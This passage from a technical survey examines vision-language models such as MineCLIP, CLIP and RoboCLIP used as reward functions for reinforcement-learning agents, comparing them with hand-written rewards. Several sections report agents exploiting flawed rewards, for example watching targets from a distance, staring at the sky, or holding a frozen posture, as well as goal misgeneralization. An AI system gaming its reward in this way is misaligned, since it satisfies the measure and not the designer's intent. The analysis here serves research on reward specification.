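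The comparison agents also learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the two groups differed in more than their image networks. Isolating the effect of the reward would require comparing agents with the same image network and learning algorithm, some trained on MineCLIP's reward and some on the manual one. The published comparison does not include the manual-reward agents.

The test has a more basic limit as evidence about goals, because changing the weather changes how a cow looks but doesn't separate cows from the features that accompanied them in training. When the other animals are pigs and sheep, an agent that attacks whatever is brown does about as well as one that attacks cows, even in a storm, so it could pass the test. To detect such an agent, researchers would have to break the link between the goal and the proxy, as the CoinRun experiments do. The fall in cow-hunting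 success is also ambiguous, because a success rate alone doesn't show whether the agents chased the wrong animal or failed to catch the right one.

In a smaller test, the agent trained on all twelve tasks was told to hunt a pig. It had learned to hunt cows and sheep, but it succeeded only 1.3% of the time. After some further training with MineCLIP's reward it reached 46.0%, while an agent starting from scratch with the same amount of practice stayed at 0%. The earlier training helped the agent learn the new task, but it could rarely do the task from the instruction alone.

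### Why hunting went wrong elsewhere

Other researchers got very different results from MineCLIP. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained agents with the officially released model and reached only 11.6% on hunting a cow, against the original 83.5%, but 73.2% on shearing a sheep, against the original 12.1%. Jiang and Lu, who left out self-imitation and the original penalty for jerky actions, got 3.8% on hunting a cow. The set-ups also differed in other ways, including the wording of the prompts. Still, results for the same reward model differed by 60 to 80 points, which is a good reason not to rely on any single row of the original table.

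Both groups attributed the trouble with hunting to MineCLIP's score, which is high whenever the target is in view and increases only weakly as the agent gets closer. A cow runs away once hit, so the agent has to chase it and strike again, but it can collect plenty of reward by watching from a distance. On the chicken task, Jiang and colleagues found that the agent kept looking at the sky, which MineCLIP evidently scored highly. They blamed videos whose narration didn't match the picture.

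Their remedy was a new model, CLIP4MC. They first cleaned the data by making new transcripts, cutting clips at scene changes and discarding poorly matched pairs. Then they changed the training so that the score would reflect how large the target appears on screen. When it appears small, the training procedure sometimes swaps the matching video for a mismatched one, with probability

P_swap = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − s/τ)

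where s is the fraction of the image that the target fills and τ is a threshold. A target at half the threshold size gets swapped a quarter of the time. The model thus learns to be less confident about distant targets, and the reward rises as the agent approaches.

| Task | Official MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
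| Hunt pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The figures are success rates in per cent over four training runs. On milking and shearing, which don't require chasing an animal, the three models scored within a few points of one another. The comparison somewhat favours the two new models, because the researchers chose a version of each based on its results on the reinforcement-learning tasks and could not do the same for the official model.

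The results with the cleaned data also suggest that performance on other tasks can be a poor guide to a model's value as a reward. A version trained without the filter for target size was slightly better at matching videos to text, but reached 12.1% on hunting a cow, against 17.3% with the filter. The gap is uncertain with so few runs, but it fits the ocean result, where a model's skill at recognising success did little to predict how well it worked as a reward.

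Jiang and Lu extended the idea by rewarding target size directly. Their method, COPL, uses a modified MineCLIP to mark which patches of the image contain the target, then gives more reward when the target fills more patches and when those patches are nearer the centre of the view. Agents trained this way hunted cows successfully 71.3% of the time, sheep 68.8%, pigs 58.3% and chickens 29.5%. Agents trained with the ordinary MineCLIP reward succeeded no more than 5.3% of the time with any of the four animals.

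Both methods work by restoring the manual reward's term for getting closer to the target. They estimate it from the image instead of reading it from the simulator, which is useful where no simulator state is available. But people decided that approaching the target counts as progress. COPL's reward also ignores the verb, as Jiang and Lu acknowledge, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same guidance and only the success check distinguishes them.

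### Written rewards in later Minecraft work

A language model can also write the reward as code. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a reward function, analyze the agent's failed episodes and revise the code. All their agents started from a policy that had learned some basic skills by imitation. When the task was only to approach a cow, agents succeeded 56.3% of the time with GPT-4's reward, 44.9% with MineCLIP's and 12.6% with a sparse reward. For approaching a tree, the rates were 73.4%, 65.6% and 4.3%.

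MineCLIP did well here, perhaps because the task is mostly a matter of bringing the target into view. It helped much less in the underground search for diamonds, where it reached 40.5%, against 38.9% for the starting policy and 45.2% for GPT-4's code. Li and colleagues explain that underground scenes look so alike that MineCLIP gives them nearly the same score. GPT-4's code had the advantage of reading distances to nearby blocks from the game.

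The reward code also had faults. One version rewarded movement, so the agent walked back and forth. Another penalised having lava in view, so the agent looked up or down to avoid seeing it and stopped exploring. GPT-4 could fix both faults by changing a few lines, whereas Jiang and colleagues went back to the training data to address the chicken-hunting agent's tendency to look at the sky.

Other teams kept hand-written reward terms. *RL-GPT* uses the MineCLIP reward but adds a reward based on distance, which it takes from the simulator. For milking a cow, *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a hand-written formula that gives the agent a small bonus each time it gets closer to the cow than before, and 10 for getting the milk.

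### Asked for sand, given dirt

Another Minecraft test comes closer to separating goals. Jiang and Lu trained several kinds of agent on COPL's reward combined with a success check. Some received the instruction as a text vector, while others received a map of the target's location in the image. On familiar gathering tasks such as milking cows and picking flowers, both kinds succeeded 70 to 76% of the time.

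The agents then received instructions with new targets and a tempting alternative nearby. When told to collect sand where they could also dig dirt, agents that received text picked sand in 10 to 14% of the cases where they collected either. Agents that received the map picked sand in about 70%, though this varied widely between training runs. Over four such tasks, the text agents collected the right thing 38 to 39% of the time and the map agents 74%. In a similar test with unfamiliar animals, about 42% of the text agents' kills were of the right animal, compared with 93% for the map agents.

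The success check gave no reward for dirt, so the reward did not cause the mistake, and the agents could clearly dig. This looks much like goal misgeneralization, although the text agents may just not have learned what "sand" refers to, and dirt may have been easier to find. Since both kinds of agent trained on the same reward, the difference came from the form of the policy's instruction.

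## CLIP without fine-tuning in a humanoid, a virtual house and Android apps

In Minecraft, the original CLIP failed as a reward on all eight tasks that had a success check, so Fan and colleagues had to train it on gameplay videos. Two studies from 2023 found that CLIP models could work in other settings without extra training. Rocamonde and colleagues taught poses to a simulated humanoid robot. At Google DeepMind, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents in a virtual house and on an emulated Android phone. In both studies' main experiments, CLIP supplied the whole reward, whereas a hand-written success check had also rewarded the Minecraft agents. The two studies therefore test more directly whether a sentence and a model can specify a task. But neither reports training an agent on a hand-written reward for comparison, so they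 can't show which kind works better.

### A second sentence for the baseline

The cosine similarity between an image and a sentence depends on everything in the image, including details irrelevant to the task. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed correcting for this with *goal-baseline regularization*, which uses a second sentence describing the scene in its ordinary state. For kneeling, the goal sentence is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

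CLIP turns the goal, the baseline and the current image into vectors g, b and s, each scaled to length 1. The direction from b to g should represent what changes when a robot kneels. The method draws a line through b and g, finds the point on it nearest to s, called proj(s), and moves s some or all of the way there. The reward depends on how close the result is to g:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

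The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity. At 1 it ignores any difference between images that lies at right angles to the line.

Suppose the vectors had only three entries, with the first two depending on the robot's pose and the third on how much floor is in view. Let the goal be g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the baseline be b = (1, 0, 0). A standing robot gives s = (1, 0, 0), the same as the baseline, while a kneeling robot surrounded by floor gives s = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The plain cosine reward is 0.80 for standing and 0.60 for kneeling, so standing scores higher even though the goal is to kneel. With α = 0.5, the reward for standing remains 0.80 but the reward for kneeling rises to 0.89. With α = 1, kneeling gets 0.99.

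The line may also miss something that matters, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune. Tuning it requires other evidence of which rewards are good, such as human labels, and a designer with a new task may not have any. On kneeling, intermediate values brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for smaller CLIP models. On the three poses agents had failed to learn, α = 0.2 made little difference and larger values made performance worse. The main humanoid results use α = 0, which is the plain cosine reward.

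### Eight poses

Rocamonde and colleagues wrote a single sentence for each of eight poses. For each pose, they trained agents with four random seeds for ten million steps, in episodes of 100 steps. They kept the saved agent with the highest CLIP reward and had a person watch 100 of its episodes. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps.

The chosen agents succeeded in every episode at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. The success rate was 64% for putting hands on hips and 0% for crossing arms and for standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot, which has round feet. The researchers suspect the other two failed because both poses look so much like ordinary standing that CLIP couldn't detect the difference. They tried other prompts and training settings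 for the three failures without much improvement. For the five successes, they used the first sentence they thought of as the prompt.

Choosing the agent with the highest CLIP reward makes the five successes more convincing. If an agent had found a strange posture that CLIP wrongly scored as kneeling, this procedure would have tended to select that agent. But the figures cover one selected agent per pose, so they don't show how often a training run succeeds.

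The rater was one of the paper's authors, and Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure was basic and might be biased. They posted videos so readers could judge for themselves. The rater sorted episodes into five groups, for success in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. The main text counts 50 steps as a success, which is fairly lenient, because a robot could kneel for 50 steps, fall over and still pass. A note in the appendix counts only values above 50, and the difference could matter for a middling result such as hands on hips.

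A larger gap in the evidence is that these poses have no hand-written reward to compare with CLIP's. Rocamonde and colleagues chose them because they are hard to specify by hand, but the rater's instructions suggest that some are not very hard. Kneeling, for example, required the robot to have both knees on the floor and not be losing its balance. A programmer could turn most of that into a success check. Writing a dense reward that an agent could learn from would take more work, and the lotus position would be harder still. Standing up already had a built-in height reward, but the paper doesn't compare it with CLIP's.

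The humanoid results therefore show that agents trained on a CLIP reward can satisfy a human judge on some visually distinctive poses, and that a designer can write a sentence instead of a formula. They do not include a comparison with a competent hand-written reward, which would have taken one more experiment.

### Changing what CLIP sees

Designers still had to adjust the environment. With the simulator's standard colours and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded in only 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%. The standard camera moves with the robot and can make some poses impossible to judge. When Rocamonde and colleagues also replaced it with a fixed one that looked slightly down at the robot, the success rate rose to 100%.

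The researchers saw the same effect in MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The usual graphics are a line and a simple car shape. With these, CLIP's reward for "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" was highest in roughly the right place but rose and fell erratically on the way there, and no agent learned the task. After they added textures to the mountain and car, the reward followed the slope much better, provided they also used the baseline sentence. Agents then succeeded every time for most values of α.

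In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode normally ends when the pole falls. Any positive reward, even a constant one, would then teach the agent to keep the pole up, because longer episodes collect more reward. The researchers fixed the episode length so that the agent had to learn from CLIP's scores, and it still succeeded.

Changing colours and cameras is probably easier than designing a reward formula, and one set of changes worked for all eight humanoid poses. But making these changes is still part of specifying the task. A designer who doesn't know that CLIP needs realistic textures could describe the task well and still get a poor agent. On a physical robot, the designer can move the camera but has less control over how the world looks.

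### Model size and agreement with human labels

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models as reward models for kneeling. Agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with ViT-bigG-14, the largest publicly available CLIP model at the time, always did, over two training runs.

They also compared each model's reward with human labels using the EPIC distance. For a reward that depends only on the state reached, the step that removes shaping just subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. The calculation therefore reduces to the correlation ρ between CLIP's scores and labels of 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else:

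ρ = (SD of labels / SD of scores) × (mean score of goal images − mean score of other images)

Suppose half the images show kneeling, so the labels have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that kneeling images score 0.30 on average, the others average 0.26, and all the scores together have a standard deviation of 0.04. Then ρ = (0.5/0.04) × (0.30 − 0.26) = 0.5, and the EPIC distance is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5. The distance would be about 0.71 for a reward uncorrelated with the labels and about 0.22 for one with a correlation of 0.9.

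The distance fell fairly smoothly as the models grew, but success jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest. A designer could have used the distance to see that the rewards were improving, but not to predict which model would be good enough to train an agent.

The labelled images came from agents trained with the largest model, so they show only the postures those agents passed through. An agent trained with a smaller model might find other postures that its reward scores too highly, and the labels would not reveal those errors. The distance also penalises variation in reward within each group, so a reward could rank every kneeling image above every other image and still have a correlation well below 1.

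Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they had found. But they warned that the risk of leaving out part of the designer's intent grows as tasks become too complex for one prompt. For such tasks they suggested specifying the reward in several steps, perhaps through a dialogue between the model and the user, and monitoring the trained agent independently. They left open how robust the rewards would be to agents that optimise them harder.

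### Choosing among rival goals

A raw cosine score doesn't show whether the agent has finished, and it can be high for images that don't meet the instruction. Baumli and colleagues wanted a yes-or-no reward. Like MineCLIP's reward, theirs depends on a comparison with rival sentences as well as the intended goal. If c is the image's similarity to the intended goal and c₁, c₂ and so on are its similarities to all the goals on the list, including the intended one, the probability of the intended goal is

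p = exp(c/τ) / (exp(c₁/τ) + exp(c₂/τ) + …)

This formula is a *softmax*. The temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the highest similarity. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the goal is to open the calculator, and a screenshot has a similarity of 0.30 to the calculator, 0.26 to the clock and 0.24 to the web browser. The probability of the calculator is 0.84 with τ = 0.02 and 0.45 with τ = 0.1. If the threshold is 0.5, the screenshot earns a reward only with τ = 0.02.

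The softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so their overall level has no effect. A screenshot with similarities of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.18 matches all three descriptions poorly, but with τ = 0.02 the calculator description still gets a probability of 0.79 and the agent still gets its reward. This could happen on a settings page, for example, if no rival description mentions one. Baumli and colleagues drew the rival descriptions at random from goals they knew to be achievable in the environment, and kept the same list throughout training.

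An episode ended as soon as the agent received a reward, so it couldn't collect more by staring at a high-scoring view, as some Minecraft agents did. But a single false positive from CLIP ended the episode with the same reward as a real success.

### True reward on new goals

In the virtual house, called Playhouse, the agent has to find an object and get as close to it as possible, lift an object, or put one object near another. On the Android phone, the agent swipes and taps to open the right app, from either ten common apps or a larger set with fifty more. The simulators could check success exactly, but Baumli and colleagues used those checks only for evaluation, not for training.

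As agents earned more reward from CLIP, their true reward also rose, including on goals held out from training. A systematic gap remained between the two rewards. Baumli and colleagues attribute it to CLIP's errors, but they measured CLIP's reward on the training goals and the true reward on the held-out ones. Some of the gap could therefore come from agents doing worse on goals they weren't trained on. Measuring both rewards on the same episodes would separate the two causes.

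Baumli and colleagues also looked for reward hacking and saw none within their training budget. This is useful evidence because the agents were optimising only the CLIP reward, but it covers only those agents. Pan and colleagues found that flawed rewards can look harmless until agents become more capable, so a longer run or a better learning algorithm might have exposed errors that these agents never reached.

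An agent trained on the exact checks would also have been a good comparison, because it would have shown how much CLIP's errors reduced performance. It would probably have been hard to beat, since a model could hardly capture the intent better than a check for whether the calculator is open.

Larger models gave better rewards here too. Baumli and colleagues tested models ranging from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse episodes. They measured *precision*, the share of rewards that go to real successes, and *recall*, the share of real successes that get a reward. Raising the threshold β usually improves precision but lowers recall, and larger models offered a better trade-off. Agents trained on their rewards also did better on held-out goals. This supports the kneeling result, which relied on one author's ratings, with evidence from a range of tasks and an automatic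 check of success.

### Wording the goal

For the Android tasks, Baumli and colleagues compared four ways of writing the goal, with the app's name in the gap:

- Open [app]
- Open the [app] app
- Screenshot of [app]
- Screenshot of [app] on Android

The more descriptive and specific wordings produced better agents. Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which tend to describe a picture and rarely give commands. A user would naturally say "Open Gmail", but "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" is closer to a caption.

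The designer therefore has to describe an image in which the goal has been achieved, and this description can lose some of the intent. For example, an app store page about Gmail might also pass as a screenshot of Gmail, although Gmail is not open. The four wordings express the same intent, so the differences in performance come from how CLIP encodes them. A designer can't tell which of two reasonable sentences will work without testing them.

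Newer vision-language models still have this problem. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) investigates how they give the same robot episode different rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) optimises the wording, using three to ten demonstrations of a task to search for an instruction that rewards successes but not failures. This can make the reward more accurate, but the designer has to provide demonstrations as well as a sentence.

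### Poses and movements

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the CLIP reward on a different humanoid and compared it with hand-written rewards, which the earlier experiments had not done. One set of agents trained on the benchmark's own task reward. Another trained on the task reward plus a CLIP score, following Rocamonde and colleagues. A third used the researchers' own method, which adds a score from a model that compares text with video clips filmed from four directions. The table gives the average return on the task reward over three training runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

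| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP score | With video score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 | 735 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Sit, simple | 822 | 294 | 861 |
| Sit, hard | 512 | 323 | 757 |
| Balance, simple | 257 | 654 | 300 |
| Balance, hard | 92 | 107 | 96 |

Adding the CLIP score improved standing and simple balancing, made little difference to walking or hard balancing, and made running, stairs and sliding much worse. Luo and colleagues explain that running requires the legs to alternate, but a reward based on single images is highest for whichever frozen posture looks most like running. The agent therefore gets the most reward by staying in that posture. Better recognition of individual images would not fix this, because the limitation is in the form of the reward.

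It doesn't explain the poor results on the two sitting tasks, which involve static poses like those in the original experiment. Model size may have contributed, since Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, one of the three CLIP models that had scored 0% on kneeling. They also rendered only one episode in nine and trained a second model to estimate the score for the rest, because running CLIP at every step took too much computation. The comparison therefore puts the original method at a disadvantage.

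Agents trained with the video score added to the task reward did better than agents trained on the task reward alone on eight of the nine tasks, even though the task reward was also the measure of success. This is good evidence that the added score helped agents learn, but weaker evidence that it captured the designer's intent.

Luo and colleagues give one example that bears directly on intent. In the hard sitting task, the formula gave high rewards to a robot sitting on the chair's leg, leaning against the chair or perching on its edge, because it was close to the chair. Their shaped reward gave these postures low scores, and most people would probably agree. However, the researchers picked these examples from 20 episodes and didn't ask people to rate a larger sample.

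Camera position still affected returns. On the hard sitting task, agents trained with a single view averaged between 452 and 724, with the side views doing best. For running, the view from behind the starting angle, at 180°, gave 875, while the other three gave between 568 and 651. If views are drawn at random, the designer doesn't have to find the best one, but for running this gave a lower return than the best single view.

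### Bigger models and fuller instructions

Newer systems mostly use models that can describe a video and reason about it in words, but CLIP is still attractive because it is fast. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image, while a model that wrote captions took about two seconds. With a baseline penalty, CLIP correctly recognised progress in 13 of 18 test steps, compared with 12 for the best captioning set-up. The test is far too small to show which is more accurate, but a 400-fold difference in speed matters when training needs millions of images.

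The expectation that scale would help has largely held up. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 general-purpose models as judges of robot videos. It found that more capable models ranked successful, mediocre and failed attempts more accurately, using price as a rough guide to capability. Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, a rank agreement of 0.734 on a scale from −1 to 1.

How researchers extract the reward can matter as much as the model's size. In *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a video shows a completed task. On one benchmark of successful robot episodes, an 8-billion-parameter model tracked progress better than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.86), though the larger model was slightly ahead on another collection. When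 the 8-billion-parameter model instead wrote out progress estimates for shuffled frames, its correlation on the first benchmark fell to 0.32. These correlations measure only whether the score rises over time in successful episodes, so a score based only on elapsed time would also do well. Chen and colleagues therefore checked separately that the score depended on the instruction.

Researchers have also moved towards fuller specifications, much as Rocamonde and colleagues recommended. In Memmel and colleagues' method, the model describes what the robot did before it is given the robot's intended task. It then writes what success would look like and scores the description against that. In one test, adding only the written success criterion to a direct request raised rank agreement from 0.486 to 0.561, and the full method reached 0.626. The criterion shows how the model interpreted the task,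 so a designer could read it and object. But the model still has to guess anything the instruction leaves out.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) cites Baumli and colleagues and uses Gemini as a "universal reward function" for an agent that plays video games. Gemini watches each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 using a written rubric that covers both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of episodes. This lets people correct how the model interprets the task before training begins.

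In ASKA, a survival game it had not trained on, the agent at first scored above 50, the threshold for success, on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed the threshold on all of them. Gemini supplied both the training reward and these final scores, so an agent that had learned to exploit Gemini's errors would also have scored higher. Better evidence comes from a separate test with a full training set-up, in which people instructed the improved agent directly. It progressed much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

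### Phone agents and hand-written checks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GSAR*, directly compared hand-written rewards with rewards from a vision-language model. They trained the same phone agent with each on 42 tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, whose own scripts supplied the hand-written rewards. On the full benchmark, the agent succeeded 26.7% of the time before this training, 30.2% after training with the model's rewards, and 32.8% after training with the scripts' rewards.

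The hand-written reward therefore did better, though by only 2.6 points. It also had an advantage, because the benchmark measures success with the same kind of script. If a script were too strict or too lenient, an agent trained on it would learn to meet the same faulty standard. Human ratings of both agents would show whether this advantage explains any of the difference.

To get that close, the model needed a screenshot of the completed task, with the important parts of the screen marked, and a record of the agent's actions, rather than just a sentence. With the record but no screenshot, accuracy at judging completed episodes ranged from 64.4% for the smallest of four models to 87.9% for the best. Adding the marked screenshot raised all four to between 90.2% and 92.7%. Giving the smallest model the screenshot therefore improved accuracy more than switching to the best model without it.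 But Zhang and colleagues point out that relying on a single screenshot can rule out other acceptable ways of finishing a task.

A more detailed written standard can also help. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which covers another phone agent, replaced a single overall verdict with a list of conditions that all had to hold, each tied to a particular screenshot, and had the model judge every episode five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%, which the report attributes to measuring the same objective more accurately. The list resembles a hand-written success check, except that a model decides whether each condition holds.

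Developers generally use model judges for tasks that lack hand-written checks. In *MobileRL* (2025), one set of training tasks had such checks and another did not, so the researchers trained a vision-language model to judge the second set. The model agreed with verified labels on 86% of 1,000 test episodes. Training went more smoothly on the tasks with hand-written checks, and the researchers concluded that their model could not fully match the accuracy of those checks.

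## RoboCLIP, a reward from one video or one sentence

CLIP scores single images, so a CLIP reward can't distinguish a running robot from one frozen in mid-stride. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead scores a video of the agent's whole episode. The designer specifies the task with a sentence or one video of somebody doing it. Agents trained this way did two to three times as well as those trained with competing imitation-learning methods, but this result provides little evidence about hand-written rewards because they weren't part of the comparison.

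### One score for a whole episode

RoboCLIP normally uses S3D rather than CLIP, despite its name. S3D is a video model trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with text. The clips include no robot manipulation. Sontakke and colleagues hoped that training on such varied footage had made S3D insensitive to the actor, the camera angle and the background, so that it would recognise the same activity when a robot did it.

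An episode lasts 128 steps. RoboCLIP reduces its video to 32 frames, which S3D turns into a single vector v. S3D also turns the instruction into a vector d, using its text network for a sentence and its video network for a demonstration. The agent gets nothing until the last step, when it receives

r = d · v

This is the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths, as cosine similarity does, so the score depends on their lengths as well as their directions. If d = (3, 4), an episode with v = (1.5, 2) scores 12.5, and its cosine similarity is 1 because v points in the same direction as d. An episode with v = (6, 0) scores 18, even though its cosine similarity is only 0.6.

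RoboCLIP gives a reward as rarely as a success check does, but it scores different failures differently, so an agent can learn from a near miss. The agent still has to work out which of the 128 steps earned the score. To examine the effect of a video-based reward, Sontakke and colleagues computed the reward from video alone but gave the policy the simulator's exact state. USC Viterbi noted in its announcement of the work, *Once is enough* (2023), that all the experiments took place in simulation.

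### Better than imitation from one demonstration

Sontakke and colleagues compared RoboCLIP with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. Each trains a network to distinguish the expert's states from the agent's, then rewards the agent for states that resemble the expert's. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that these methods normally need many demonstrations, and here they got one. But GAIL and AIRL had the advantage of using the simulator's exact states, while RoboCLIP computed its reward from images.

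The first experiments used Metaworld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tabletop tasks such as closing a drawer. Sontakke and colleagues specified three tasks with the sentences "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" and "robot pushing red button". Agents trained only on the similarity score could already complete the tasks, and earned more than twice as much of the benchmark's own reward as the GAIL and AIRL agents. The second sentence doesn't mention a door, although its task is called Door-Close. As with the phone apps, the designer had to describe what the scene looks like.

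Sontakke and colleagues also tried videos from outside the simulator, including an animated hand pushing a button and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge. RoboCLIP again beat the imitation methods by a factor of two to three. On two harder tasks, pushing a coffee mug and opening a tap, agents sometimes approached the object but didn't complete the task. The researchers then fine-tuned them on a robot demonstration that included the actions, which raised their reward by about 200%.

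These results show that a pretrained video model can make better use of one demonstration than methods without pretraining, which is useful to someone who has a video but no reward formula. But Metaworld already has a hand-written dense reward for each task, and outperforming GAIL and AIRL doesn't show that RoboCLIP captures the task better than those rewards do.

### The edited video

RoboCLIP did beat the dense reward once. Suppose the designer wants a robot to push a drawer shut but only has a video of it pushing a button. Sontakke and colleagues edited the video's vector with text:

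d = video(pushing a button) − text("red button") + text("green drawer")

Before any fine-tuning in Drawer-Close, an agent trained on similarity to this vector scored higher than one trained on the dense task reward. It also beat an agent trained with a sentence alone. The success of the arithmetic suggests that S3D represents the motion and the object somewhat separately.

The result is much weaker as evidence about intent. The task reward was also the measure of performance, so the agent trained on it can only have lost by learning too slowly. The comparison may not show even that, because in the sentence experiments the RoboCLIP agents had an earlier training phase and the dense-reward agent did not. If the same was true here, the agent trained with the edited video beat one that had barely started learning. The result also comes from a single task.

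### Was the twirl part of the task?

In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, Sontakke and colleagues gave RoboCLIP one video for each of three tasks: moving a kettle, sliding a cabinet open and opening a hinged cabinet. Agents trained with RoboCLIP learned all three, while those trained with GAIL or AIRL mostly never touched the objects.

In the hinge video, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist while opening the door. The trained policy copied the twirl and missed the handle, but its twirling hand pushed the door near the hinge and opened it. In the sliding task, the policy copied the demonstrator's wide circular swing, missed the handle on the first pass, then adjusted to reach it.

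Franka Kitchen's task reward depends only on how close the object is to its target position, so it counts the hinge episode as a success. Whether the designer would agree depends on what the video was meant to convey:

- If the designer only wanted an open door, the twirl was an accident of the demonstration, and a reward for copying it could favour a stylish failure over a plain success.
- If the designer wanted the robot to use the handle, the policy copied the decoration and missed the part that mattered. A push 5 cm from a hinge takes eight times the force of a pull on a handle 40 cm away, which could damage a real cabinet.
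- If the designer wanted the trick itself, the policy got the twirl right.

One video can't distinguish these. The problem lies in the specification, not in the policy pursuing an unrewarded goal, because the reward was similarity to a video that included a twirl. Leaving how the robot moves the door out of a hand-written reward for the door's angle is also a choice, but a reader can see it in the formula.

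RoboCLIP worked best with a single video. Showing it several demonstrations in different styles, so that only the task stayed the same, made the results worse. Adding the scores from two demonstrations is the same as comparing the episode's vector v with the sum of the demonstration vectors, since d₁ · v + d₂ · v = (d₁ + d₂) · v. Sontakke and colleagues suspect that this sum may not match the vector of any successful episode.

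### Single images and the choice of checkpoint

To test whether video mattered, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP, which compared the last image of each episode with a sentence. This gave the agent no useful signal, which they attribute to the missing information about motion. That is plausible, but the swap also changed the models' training data and replaced the demonstration with a sentence. The last image of a cabinet task usually shows whether the door is open, so a larger CLIP model might have worked, as one did with the kneeling humanoid.

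A more serious limitation affects all of RoboCLIP's results. The researchers trained each agent for a fixed number of steps, then kept the checkpoint (saved version) that scored highest on the true task reward. They admit that this would be difficult on a real robot, where no such reward exists and a person would have to watch the training.

Suppose an agent's success rate over five checkpoints is 5%, 20%, 70%, 30% and 10%, while its similarity score rises throughout. Choosing the checkpoint by true reward gives 70%, but choosing it by similarity gives 10%. Because the published scores were selected by true reward, they show that training on similarity produced a good policy at some point, but not that behaviour kept improving as similarity rose. Rocamonde and colleagues chose their humanoid agents by CLIP reward, which is a much harder test of the reward.

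### Later tests

Other researchers have mostly found RoboCLIP to be weak. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten Metaworld tasks with one demonstration video each. An agent's score was the number of time steps it spent in a successful state, divided by the expert's number. RoboCLIP averaged 0.05, with 0.47 on closing a door, which varied widely between three training runs, and 0 on the other nine tasks. A simple hand-written rule that tracked how many demonstration frames the agent had matched in order averaged 0.26.

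Huey and colleagues didn't replicate RoboCLIP exactly. Because of software problems, they trained it with a different learning algorithm from the one in the original paper and the one they used for the methods they compared it with. They also describe its score as a cosine similarity. Perhaps most importantly, they evaluated the final checkpoint instead of using the true reward to pick the best one.

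The text version has a more basic problem. It can match a video to the right task and still be unable to tell whether the robot succeeded, and an agent needs that information to learn. Sontakke and colleagues correlated its scores with the true reward on ten videos per Metaworld task, and for each task the correct description gave the highest correlation. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which Sontakke co-wrote, then tested whether it could rank failed, nearly successful and successful episodes of the same task. The average rank correlation over 17 tasks was 0.00. Text-only RoboCLIP also did poorly in *RL-VLM-F* (2024), although *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran it and got higher scores.

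Training the model on robot videos helps somewhat. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned RoboCLIP on videos of 40 Metaworld tasks and tested it on six others. It compared success rates at the point in training where agents using the benchmark's hand-written dense reward succeeded at least 98% of the time. Agents using RoboCLIP succeeded 50% of the time, against 41% for a sparse reward alone, a gap well within the margin of error. The hand-written reward led by almost 50 percentage points, though the paper had deliberately chosen tasks that the dense reward could solve, which favoured that reward.

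RoboCLIP was also a baseline in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, where it never succeeded on any of four difficult Metaworld tasks. Even agents trained on the true success check peaked at around 60 to 80% success on those tasks.

### Deciding what to copy

RoboCLIP's successors still have to decide which parts of a demonstration matter. Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA, disregards speed but insists on order. It treats each frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and keeps a running estimate, C, of how well the agent has covered the frames so far in sequence. The reward at time t is

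r = C(t, all frames but the last) × P(t, last frame)

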